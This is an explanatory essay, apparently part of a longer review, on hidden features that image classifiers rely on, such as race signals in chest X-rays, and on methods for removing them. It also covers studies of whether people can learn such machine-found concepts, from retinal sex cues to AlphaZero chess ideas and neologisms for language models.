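In practice, the expert may seldom face this problem, because developers design these methods to avoid invisible changes. Changing the pixels directly tends to produce an adversarial example, so Bender and colleagues had their program search among the images a generative model can produce, to make the changes visible and meaningful. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) also steers its search with classifiers trained to be robust. Experts found the resulting pictures of the retina realistic.

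The same precautions can keep non-robust features out of the images the expert sees. If a classifier uses both follicle size and an invisible pattern, the expert may correct its use of size and never learn about the pattern.

A generator can also lose a hidden feature by accident. Lang and colleagues note that a generator trained only to make realistic pictures may leave out subtle details that matter to the classifier. They therefore penalised theirs whenever the classifier's output differed between an original image and its reconstruction. This encourages the generator to preserve what the classifier uses, even if people can't see it. Other methods smooth away fine detail when they reconstruct an image, which could remove the information networks use to predict race, since they can do so from fine detail alone.

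### Several changes at once

A classifier of blond hair may also use the person's sex and make-up, and some generators change all three together. The teacher sees that the hair is no longer blond and correctly answers that the label has changed. Depending on the version, CFKD then discards the image or adds it to the training data with its new label. Neither stops the classifier from using make-up. A teacher could notice that the make-up had changed, but not that a hidden pattern had changed with the hair.

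In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) try to change one thing in an image at a time. They use a large pretrained network that represents each image as a list of numbers, and a "dictionary" of directions in which the list can change. Their program shifts an image's list along one direction, draws the resulting image, and checks whether the classifier's answer flips. A person then judges the direction by looking at several before-and-after pairs, so one decision can cover hundreds of images.

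The method found a shortcut that earlier work had not reported. A classifier of railway cars was using a view down the tracks as a sign of a freight car. The human teacher, who was the paper's first author, marked this direction as a shortcut, and retraining raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the test set included only 28 freight cars with tracks, and getting one more of them right would raise the average by 0.9 points, so the evidence that retraining helped is weaker than the evidence that the shortcut existed.

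The directions also sometimes change several features at once. The "tracks" edits often rearranged the whole scene, and some left no railway car. On the photographs of blond and non-blond people, judging whole directions removed 20.9% of the classifier's remaining error, compared with 32.7% when an oracle judged each image separately. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute the difference to directions that mix several features.

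They also warn that a direction may not match any concept people have. The program can confirm that the intended number changed, but it can't determine what the change means.

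## Can training remove reliance on a feature nobody has identified?

Sometimes it can. Several training methods reduce reliance on hidden features without anyone describing them. But people have to supply other information, such as each patient's race, the hospital each image came from, or a size below which changes to the input shouldn't affect the output. This information largely determines which hidden features a method can act on.

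### Declaring small changes irrelevant

For adversarial training, people supply a maximum size of change and the assumption that no change this small alters the correct label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, write the objective as

min over θ of E[max over x′ in B(x) of L(h(x′), y)]

θ stands for the weights of the network h, L is the loss, and B(x) contains every input within the limit around x. The inner step is the kind of attack described earlier, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input, which keeps its original label y. This objective covers every direction in which the image's pixels can move, including directions nobody has a concept for, whereas a label-preserving edit made by hand covers one change to one image.

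In the earlier example with two visible features, a and b, and a hidden feature h, each feature averages 1 in the direction of the label. Suppose h instead averages 0.1 and has proportionally less noise, so it is just as predictive as before. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 pushes the average of h to −0.1, while a and b still average 0.8. Adversarial training therefore gives h no weight, and accuracy on unaltered inputs is 92.1% whether or not h keeps following the label.

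If h has its original size, the same attacker lowers all three averages only to 0.8. The best weights are still 1, 1 and 4, and accuracy still drops to 60% when h stops following the label. Whether adversarial training removes h depends on how large h is compared with the limit, not on whether h is a shortcut or real signal.

Adversarial training can make a model depend more on a shortcut. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied a linear model with relevant and spurious features. When they capped how much the attack could change each input value, adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features only if these were larger in scale than the relevant ones. When they capped the overall size of the change instead, reliance increased whatever the features' relative scale. A likely reason is that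 this second kind of attack does the most damage to a classifier that depends on few features, so training spreads the weight over more of them, including spurious ones.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions. When the change to each input value was capped, training on perturbed data could reduce reliance on a spurious feature that was only moderately correlated with the label. It could do so even when the correlation was very strong, if the relevant feature was easier to learn. Their experiments used artificial data with two features, so they don't show which case is more common in photographs or X-rays.

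### What adversarial training costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images for models whose exact design has a published result under ordinary training. It also shows how the most robust model in each group performed. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

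| Images and limit | Average loss of accuracy | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from earlier publications instead of retraining the models, so differences in training recipes may account for some of the loss.

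Developers can choose a compromise that sacrifices less accuracy on unaltered images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes networks trained on a mixture of unaltered images and attacks of several sizes. A wide ResNet trained this way classified 94.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.0% for the same design in Bunzel's list of ordinary models. Its accuracy was 89.0% when attackers could change each value by 1/255, but only 48.3% when they could change each value by 8/255.

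Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from giving up real signal. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still links the trade-off to non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues did. In medicine, a faint retinal pattern that reveals blood pressure could be one of these features. Training would then enforce the false assumption that no small change to the input alters the label.

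### Why this does not cover race in X-rays

Adversarial training is unlikely to remove the race signal from a diagnostic model. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks that could predict race even from heavily blurred X-rays, and from X-rays with only the fine detail left. This doesn't prove that the signal would survive adversarial training, because a coarse pattern can also be faint, like a slight shift in overall brightness. But some features that may carry the signal are large, such as the lower collarbones and smaller upper lungs that Lang and colleagues found. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, cannot move a collarbone, so adversarial training doesn't discourage a network from using its position.

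People can also choose larger changes that they judge irrelevant, such as small rotations or shifts in contrast, and apply them at random during training. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites a 2024 study, *Drop the shortcuts*, in which such augmentation made race harder to detect and improved fairness. The researchers didn't have to know which changes disrupted the feature that carried race, but they did have to be sure that none of the changes hid signs of disease.

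### Using an attribute that somebody recorded

When people know the attribute but can't find its carrier, they can break the link between the attribute and the label in the training data. The simplest way is to give each example the weight

w = P(label) × P(attribute) ÷ P(label and attribute)

Suppose a data set has 500 X-rays of sick patients and 500 of healthy ones. Hospital A supplied 490 of the sick patients' X-rays and 10 of the healthy patients', and hospital B supplied the rest. Each of the 980 typical images (sick from A or healthy from B) gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.51, and each of the 20 exceptions gets 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25. In the weighted data, the hospital no longer predicts disease, and neither does any feature that only reveals the hospital, whether that feature is a metal token or a pattern nobody can see.

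But 20 images now supply half of the total weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², the 1,000 images are equivalent to only about 78 equally weighted ones. If the exceptions happen to share some other peculiarity, the network can easily learn that instead.

Two other methods also use groups defined by label and attribute. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) puts more weight on the groups where the model's loss has been highest. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. DFR can work only if the network has already learned the relevant features but gives them too little weight.

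Another option is to generate the missing examples. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, did this for models that predict patients' conditions from hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain staff, so a model can learn to go by the writing style. The researchers turned each note into a list of numbers and estimated how a patient's discharge summary would look if someone else had written it:

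1. They took a patient whose earlier progress note and discharge summary had the same author.
2. They looked for a patient with similar medication and laboratory results whose progress note had that author too, but whose discharge summary had a different one.
3. They subtracted the second patient's progress note from that patient's discharge summary.
4. They added the difference to the first patient's progress note.

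Nobody had to describe anyone's style, but the matching is important. Feder and colleagues give the example of a doctor who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A program that imitated this doctor without further information might add false blood pressure readings to another patient's notes.

On notes from other hospitals, the method raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points over ordinary training, and recall (the share of conditions the model found) by more than 8. Reweighting and Group DRO also helped, but less. In a second task, a version of the method that uses a language model to rewrite restaurant reviews raised accuracy from 64% to 75% when a spurious correlation changed. Reweighting reached 68%, and asking a language model for extra examples without matching lowered accuracy to 62%.

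### Erasing the attribute from the network

Researchers can also leave the data alone and remove the attribute from the network's internal features. One method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), starts by finding the direction v in which the features change with the attribute. It uses only images with the same label, so that v doesn't also capture the disease. It then erases v from an image's features x as Sharma did, but adds back a fixed amount:

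x − (x · v)v + (z · v)v

where z is the average for images without the attribute. Every image then has the same position along v, so the layers that follow cannot use that direction. A variant, RR-ClArC, keeps the features as they are and trains the network with a penalty whenever a small step along v would change its output.

Reweighting, generating examples and erasure can all work on a feature that nobody has identified, as long as somebody recorded the attribute it carries. Erasure may leave traces of the attribute, and it is hard to tell whether it has also removed signs of disease. Reweighting can also discard useful information. If a disease is more common in older people, balancing the data by age trains the model to ignore a real difference in risk. The chest X-ray models that Yang, Zhang and colleagues had made fair were not consistently fair on new data, so a correction may not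 last.

### Comparing environments

Sometimes nobody has recorded the attribute, but people know which examples came from the same hospital, scanner or year. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses such groups, called environments, to look for features whose relationship with the label stays the same. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, express this idea as a loss with a penalty:

overall loss + λ × Σ (loss of the shared classifier − loss of the best local classifier)

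The sum runs over the environments, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both classifiers use the same features. If a local classifier can do better than the shared one, the features must relate to the label differently in that environment, and the penalty pushes the network to drop them.

One example uses images of handwritten digits in two colours. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Ordinary training favours colour, which is right 85% of the time overall. But a classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. The same shape-based classifier is best in both environments, and a strong enough penalty makes the network use shape.

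Now suppose that colour is the stable feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If someone mixes the two environments and discards the record of which environment each image came from, the result is statistically identical to the first data set. In both data sets, shape matches the label 75% of the time, colour 85%, and both together 63.75%. No analysis of the mixed data can reveal which feature is stable, however many images there are.

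Lin and colleagues prove that for any mixed data set of the kind they consider, some other process with different stable features could have produced the same data. They also tested several methods on both versions of the digits, using test images in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Given the environments? | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
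|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL uses an ordinarily trained model to guess the environments, and learning from failure gives extra weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. Each method without environment labels failed on one version. EIIL appears to succeed on the first version, so testing it only there would miss its failure.

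The theorem rules out learning the stable features from inputs and labels alone, but additional information can make it possible. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses records such as the time or place of each observation to find the division into environments that makes the penalty largest, then trains the network to keep the penalty low. They derive conditions under which ZIN finds the stable features, and in their experiments it did about as well as IRM given the true environments.

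For X-rays, IRM could discourage a network from using an invisible scanner pattern whose link with disease differs between hospitals. It would miss a shortcut that works equally well in all of them. Pleural effusion labels are more common among White than Black patients in both the Boston and Stanford collections, so comparing the two would not expose the part of the link between race and label that they share. IRM can also penalise the use of a real sign of disease if one hospital has a better scanner that shows it more clearly, because the sign then predicts disease better there than elsewhere.

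IRM is also less effective in large networks, and Lin and colleagues cite work that attributes this mostly to overfitting. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any environment, so the penalty has almost nothing to compare.

### Assuming that the shortcut comes first

Developers who have neither a recorded attribute nor environments can still use Just Train Twice (JTT), which relies on the assumption that a network learns the shortcut before the relevant features. They train a first network, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and give those examples more weight when they train the final network.

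In the example with two hospitals, a first network that relied only on the hospital would misclassify exactly the 20 exceptions. Giving each of them 49 times the weight of a typical image would balance the data as well as the formula did, even though nobody had recorded the hospital. But if the first network had learned the real signs of disease, it would misclassify the patients in whom those signs are misleading. Extra weight on these patients would train the final network to rely less on those signs. The method also puts more weight on mislabelled images, which are common in X-ray collections.

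JTT also needs a first network that misclassifies the images where the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender trained ordinary networks on nine small data sets with strong shortcuts, and seven of the networks classified every training image correctly. Such a network leaves no mistakes to collect, so developers have to stop training the first network early or make it weaker. They usually choose these settings with a small validation set labeled with the attribute, which brings back part of the requirement JTT was supposed to avoid.

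In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) worked out when the assumption holds for a small network. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples (this λ is unrelated to the penalty in IRM). The remaining values are noise.

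They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut lets the network classify typical examples confidently, those examples add little to the loss, so training on them does little to teach the real rule. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut still dominates after the network has seen as much data, to within small factors, as it would need to learn the real rule without the shortcut. Accuracy then approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows.

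"Rare enough" means that λ shrinks faster than 1 ÷ log d. If the share of exceptions stays fixed instead, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too. It keeps the shortcut and handles the two in separate groups of neurons.

The theory supports JTT's assumption in both cases, at least for this kind of shortcut. It is less favourable to DFR, because retraining the last layer can't recover a rule that the earlier layer never learned. If exceptions are common enough for the network to learn both the shortcut and the rule, DFR could make use of the rule.

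The network learns the shortcut here because it is simpler than the real rule, but a hidden feature need not be simple. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks relied almost entirely on the shortcut when it was background brightness, but less when it was a person's sex, which shows up in many facial details. The race signal in X-rays is probably also a combination of many clues. If a network learns that signal later than the obvious signs of disease, the first network's mistakes won't reveal it.

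### Cleaning the images

Developers can also remove the parts of an image that a model shouldn't need. In the March 2026 preprocessing study, Sutariya and Petersen tested three methods on frontal chest X-rays. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains the lungs. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) evens out the contrast in small tiles.

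*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes diagnostic networks trained on 34,400 X-rays from Boston and tested on other Boston patients and on 51,627 patients from Stanford. It measures racial encoding with the frozen-network test described earlier and reports these AUCs, averaged over five runs.

| Preprocessing | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Diagnosis, Boston | Diagnosis, Stanford |
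|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

None of the methods changed race prediction much in Boston. At Stanford, masking lowered it most but also made diagnosis clearly worse, so the masked networks may have performed worse on images from elsewhere in general. Cropping lowered race prediction by 0.030 and diagnosis by only 0.004, which is better evidence that it removed something specific to race.

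Reducing the encoding did not reliably make the models fairer. At Stanford, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 without preprocessing, 0.068 with cropping and 0.079 with masking, even though masking reduced the encoding most. In Boston, cropping slightly increased the difference, from 0.033 to 0.035.

Cropping can remove hidden features near the edges of an X-ray without anyone knowing what they are. It can't remove a pattern inside the lungs, and the race signal is spread across the image. Masking is more thorough, but it may hide signs of disease outside the lungs, and a network can learn to use the mask's sharp edges as a new shortcut.

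### How the corrections compare when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on nine versions of the data sets described earlier, such as smiling faces with a watermark and tissue slides from two hospitals. Eight of the versions had only 800 training images, with as few as eight in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need a recorded attribute twice, once with the true attribute and once with one inferred from the network's behaviour. Inference gave usable results on only five of the nine versions. The table averages their reported accuracies, which count each group equally.

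| Method | All nine, true attribute | Five versions, true attribute | Same five, inferred attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD doesn't use the attribute, so its last two figures are the same. Its teacher was again an oracle, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend retraining the last layer on new images, but here it had to reuse training images that the network had often memorised.

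There were also some failures that the averages don't show. On one version of the tissue slides, CFKD left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, while DFR raised it to 81.8%. The researchers inspected the generated slides but couldn't work out what had gone wrong, partly because they didn't know what a correct slide should look like.

Choosing settings was also difficult. In the same eight versions, the smallest groups had only two validation images each, so a setting could look good just because the model classified both correctly by luck. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to this. With the inferred attribute, it scored 68.8% on the ovarian follicles, below the 72.5% scored without correction.

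Delzer and Bender used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to infer the attribute. For each image, SpRAy makes a heatmap of what influenced the network's decision, and it then groups similar heatmaps. A person decides which groups reflect a shortcut. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness. The watermark was present in every photograph but varied in strength, and only 20% of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. When the shortcut was a person's sex, the groups often followed background colour instead, and the researchers never obtained usable labels, even though they knew which shortcut to look for.

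## Can people learn to see and name these features?

People have learned to see at least one of these features. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors aren't trained to do this, and the ones researchers later tested did no better than chance. Since then, researchers have traced part of the signal to named features, and doctors have learned to use them.

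### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

The heat maps in the 2018 study highlighted the optic disc and blood vessels but didn't show what was different about them. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) report in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that eye doctors suggested explanations ranging from the shape of the vessels to traces of mascara. The researchers trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it classified 82.9% of new photographs correctly.

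One hypothesis involved the X chromosome. Most women have two in each cell, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so their eyes can't have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of them as female, so it evidently doesn't need the pattern.

The researchers then moved a grey square across 120 photographs to see where covering the image changed the prediction. The area around the optic disc mattered a lot in 80% of them. They also looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, and noticed that the angle between the vessels leaving the disc tends to differ between men and women.

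In an online quiz, 210 members of the public completed a tutorial on this cue, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then classified 50 more without feedback. They averaged 54% correct, and the best scored about 70%. The top scores could be luck, because if everyone's true accuracy were 54%, about three or four of the 210 would still get at least 35 of the 50 right.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had more success. They used a network as a source of ideas and then tested the ideas separately:

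1. They trained a network to predict sex, using a collection of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They looked at visualisations of what the network responded to and wrote down 14 specific differences that might exist between men's and women's eyes.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five held up.

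On average, the men's eyes had longer blood vessels than the women's, with more junctions and branches. The vessels also covered more of the upper retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Four of the nine differences disappeared in the last step, a test on new data, and without that test doctors might have learned to look for differences that don't exist.

The researchers then gave 26 eye doctors a short training session on the new features. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their scores rose by 2.63 times the typical spread in scores, an effect size of 2.63. In the online quiz, the average score was 4 percentage points above chance. Luck alone makes scores on 50 photographs vary by about 7 points, so the effect size there would be at most about 0.6. The doctors may have improved more because they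 learned several cues instead of mainly one.

*Evolution of Oculomics*, a review of signs of general health in the eye, still says that human experts cannot discern age or sex in retinal scans. For sex, this now seems true only of experts who haven't been trained to recognize it.

### How much of the signal has a name?

Delavari and colleagues tested whether men's and women's eyes differ, not whether the network uses those differences. Predicting sex from measurements alone is another way to judge how much the known features explain. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a Japanese group did this with features such as the angles of the vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc, and the colour around it, and obtained an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for race, that is about a sixth of the evidence needed to reach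 0.97. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports a slightly higher figure for measured features, 80.4%, but also concludes that they are insufficient.

The unexplained part may be smaller than this suggests, because networks don't always do so well. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images from a mixed group of hospital patients and got an AUC of only 0.80. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network trained on UK Biobank that was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the same source but 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere. Some of what these networks use may therefore be specific to one collection of photographs, rather than an anatomical feature that doctors could find.

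Eye disease could also have made the task harder for Munk and colleagues' networks. But *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks predicted sex from eyes damaged by diabetes at least as well as earlier networks trained on small data sets did, so disease doesn't always hide the difference between the sexes. If 0.80 is the right target, the measured features supply more than 80% of the evidence instead of a sixth. Both figures are rough because the studies used different patients.

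### Are people blind to adversarial changes?

Non-robust features look like a harder case, since attacks exploit them with changes too small to notice, but experiments have found that people are slightly sensitive to some of these changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosophical paper on features people find inscrutable, describes two of these experiments.

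Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs very briefly, and the alterations influenced what people thought they saw. For example, people often mistook a cat in an altered photograph for a dog. Brief viewing leaves little time to correct a first impression, so the result doesn't show what people would say after a careful look. The changes may also have made the cat look a bit like a dog, in which case they weren't invisible.

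Zhou and Firestone (2019) mostly used images that look like nonsense to people but networks confidently label as objects. They asked people to guess which label a computer had chosen. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what things look like in much the same way as people, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. Because anyone can see the patterns in these images, the experiment provides little evidence about invisible ones.

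Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, came closer to testing whether people can perceive these features. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

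This sensitivity is real, but it isn't a concept of the feature. The researchers supplied the category "cat", and people only had to choose the image that fit it better, which they could do without knowing that the images contained a pattern. Someone with a concept of a feature can notice it without a prompt, say whether a new image has it, and ask for an image without it. A person who picks the right image 55% of the time can't do any of these reliably, and would misjudge almost half of the edits they had to check.

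### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In chess, experts can see everything on the board, so all they can lack is the idea. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that only a machine had. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. The researchers treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity z. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had considered, and searched for a v such that

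v · z (preferred sequence) > v · z (weaker sequence)

at each step, while keeping as many of the numbers in v as possible at zero.

This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar to people. The researchers therefore tested whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. They kept only concepts for which this version had seldom found the right moves beforehand, which eliminated 97.6%. Of the rest, they kept those that fitted the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games better than its activity in human games.

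Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

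In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

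The evidence is promising but thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers checked for a similar general effect in the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but they ran no such comparison for the grandmasters.

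The grandmasters learned the concepts without being told which one a puzzle illustrated, and the researchers found the concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes much the same standard for understanding a machine's concept, that a person can predict how it applies to new examples. A radiologist could in principle meet that standard for a hidden feature without being able to explain the feature.

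There may be many more concepts like these. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another strong chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

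### New words for machine concepts

People can invent a name for a concept that has none. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts that only machines have. They think familiar words can mislead. For example, researchers named a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether text was positive or negative, but it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A made-up word would remind them of the difference. A long description could also identify a concept, but it would be awkward to use in a sentence, just as it would be awkward to describe a house every time if English had no word for it. They concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

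Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers, using examples that paired requests containing the word with answers sharing some trait, such as being one sentence long. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the model's description, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured whether the effect was the same.

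The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

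The descriptions often worked, but a description can pass this test without making sense to a person. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of a new word that meant one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average answer from 43 sentences to 16, and it also shortened answers from a larger model, Gemini. To a person, "lack" doesn't mean "brief", so an expert who read the model's explanation could use the word to control the model but would misunderstand what it means.

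People also already had the seven concepts, so the researchers knew what a good description should include. They came closer to a machine concept with a new word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than the usual ones. The word let the researchers control the concept but did not explain it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead.

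Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that new words steered a model better than LoRA did with the same data and settings, though LoRA may have needed different settings, as it did in the work on subliminal learning. They also found that the model sometimes explained a new word using other words it had made up, which doesn't help a person much.

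### Real feature or artefact?

Even a clear name doesn't show whether a feature is worth using. Buckner argues that some inscrutable features may be real properties of the world, while others are artefacts, meaning patterns that the method itself creates. Artefacts can still be good predictors. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light was coming from, though there was no flare in the scene. Real features can be invisible to people, such as the contrasts that many birds see in each other's plumage because they have an extra type of colour receptor.

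Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". In Buckner's version, something is grue if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every green emerald found so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The two statements differ only in what they predict about emeralds examined after that time.

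"Grue" has a name and an exact definition, and anyone can check whether an emerald has been grue so far, but that doesn't make it a good basis for prediction. A shortcut similarly fits the training data and fails afterwards. If the race signal in X-rays had a name, a hospital still couldn't tell from its name whether the signal will mean the same thing after the hospital replaces its machines.

Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used it. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that Quine's argument gives people some reason to trust familiar features but no reason to reject unfamiliar ones, especially in fields such as protein folding that their ancestors never faced.

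Buckner suggests three ways to tell real features from artefacts. Researchers can work out which design choices in a network produce a feature, check whether very different methods find the same one, and test whether changing the feature in the world has the expected effects. Non-robust features look rather like artefacts by the second test, since Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained by different methods. But agreement between methods isn't enough to show that a feature is real. If a scanner leaves a trace in every image, very different networks can all learn it, even though it carries no information about the patient's body. The third test could expose such a trace, because a hospital can change the scanner's settings and see whether the prediction changes.

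The answer also depends on what the feature is used for. A scanner's trace is an artefact to a radiologist but useful to an engineer who wants to know which machine took the image. Buckner treats "non-robust" as meaning "incomprehensible to humans", but Ilyas and colleagues use it for features that small changes can reverse. People may fail to understand robust features too, and the race signal could be one of these, so a conclusion about non-robust features wouldn't settle that case.

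### What a new concept lets an expert do

Once a feature has been described, an expert can write the missing counterfactual. An eye doctor who knows Delavari and colleagues' results could ask for the same photograph with fewer branches in the blood vessels and a lighter area around the optic disc. Software can measure the result, so the doctor wouldn't have to judge it by eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* lists 42 such measurements, including the share of red in the colour at nine places on the retina. The doctor would still have to decide whether the diagnosis stays the same, since some diseases also change the blood vessels.

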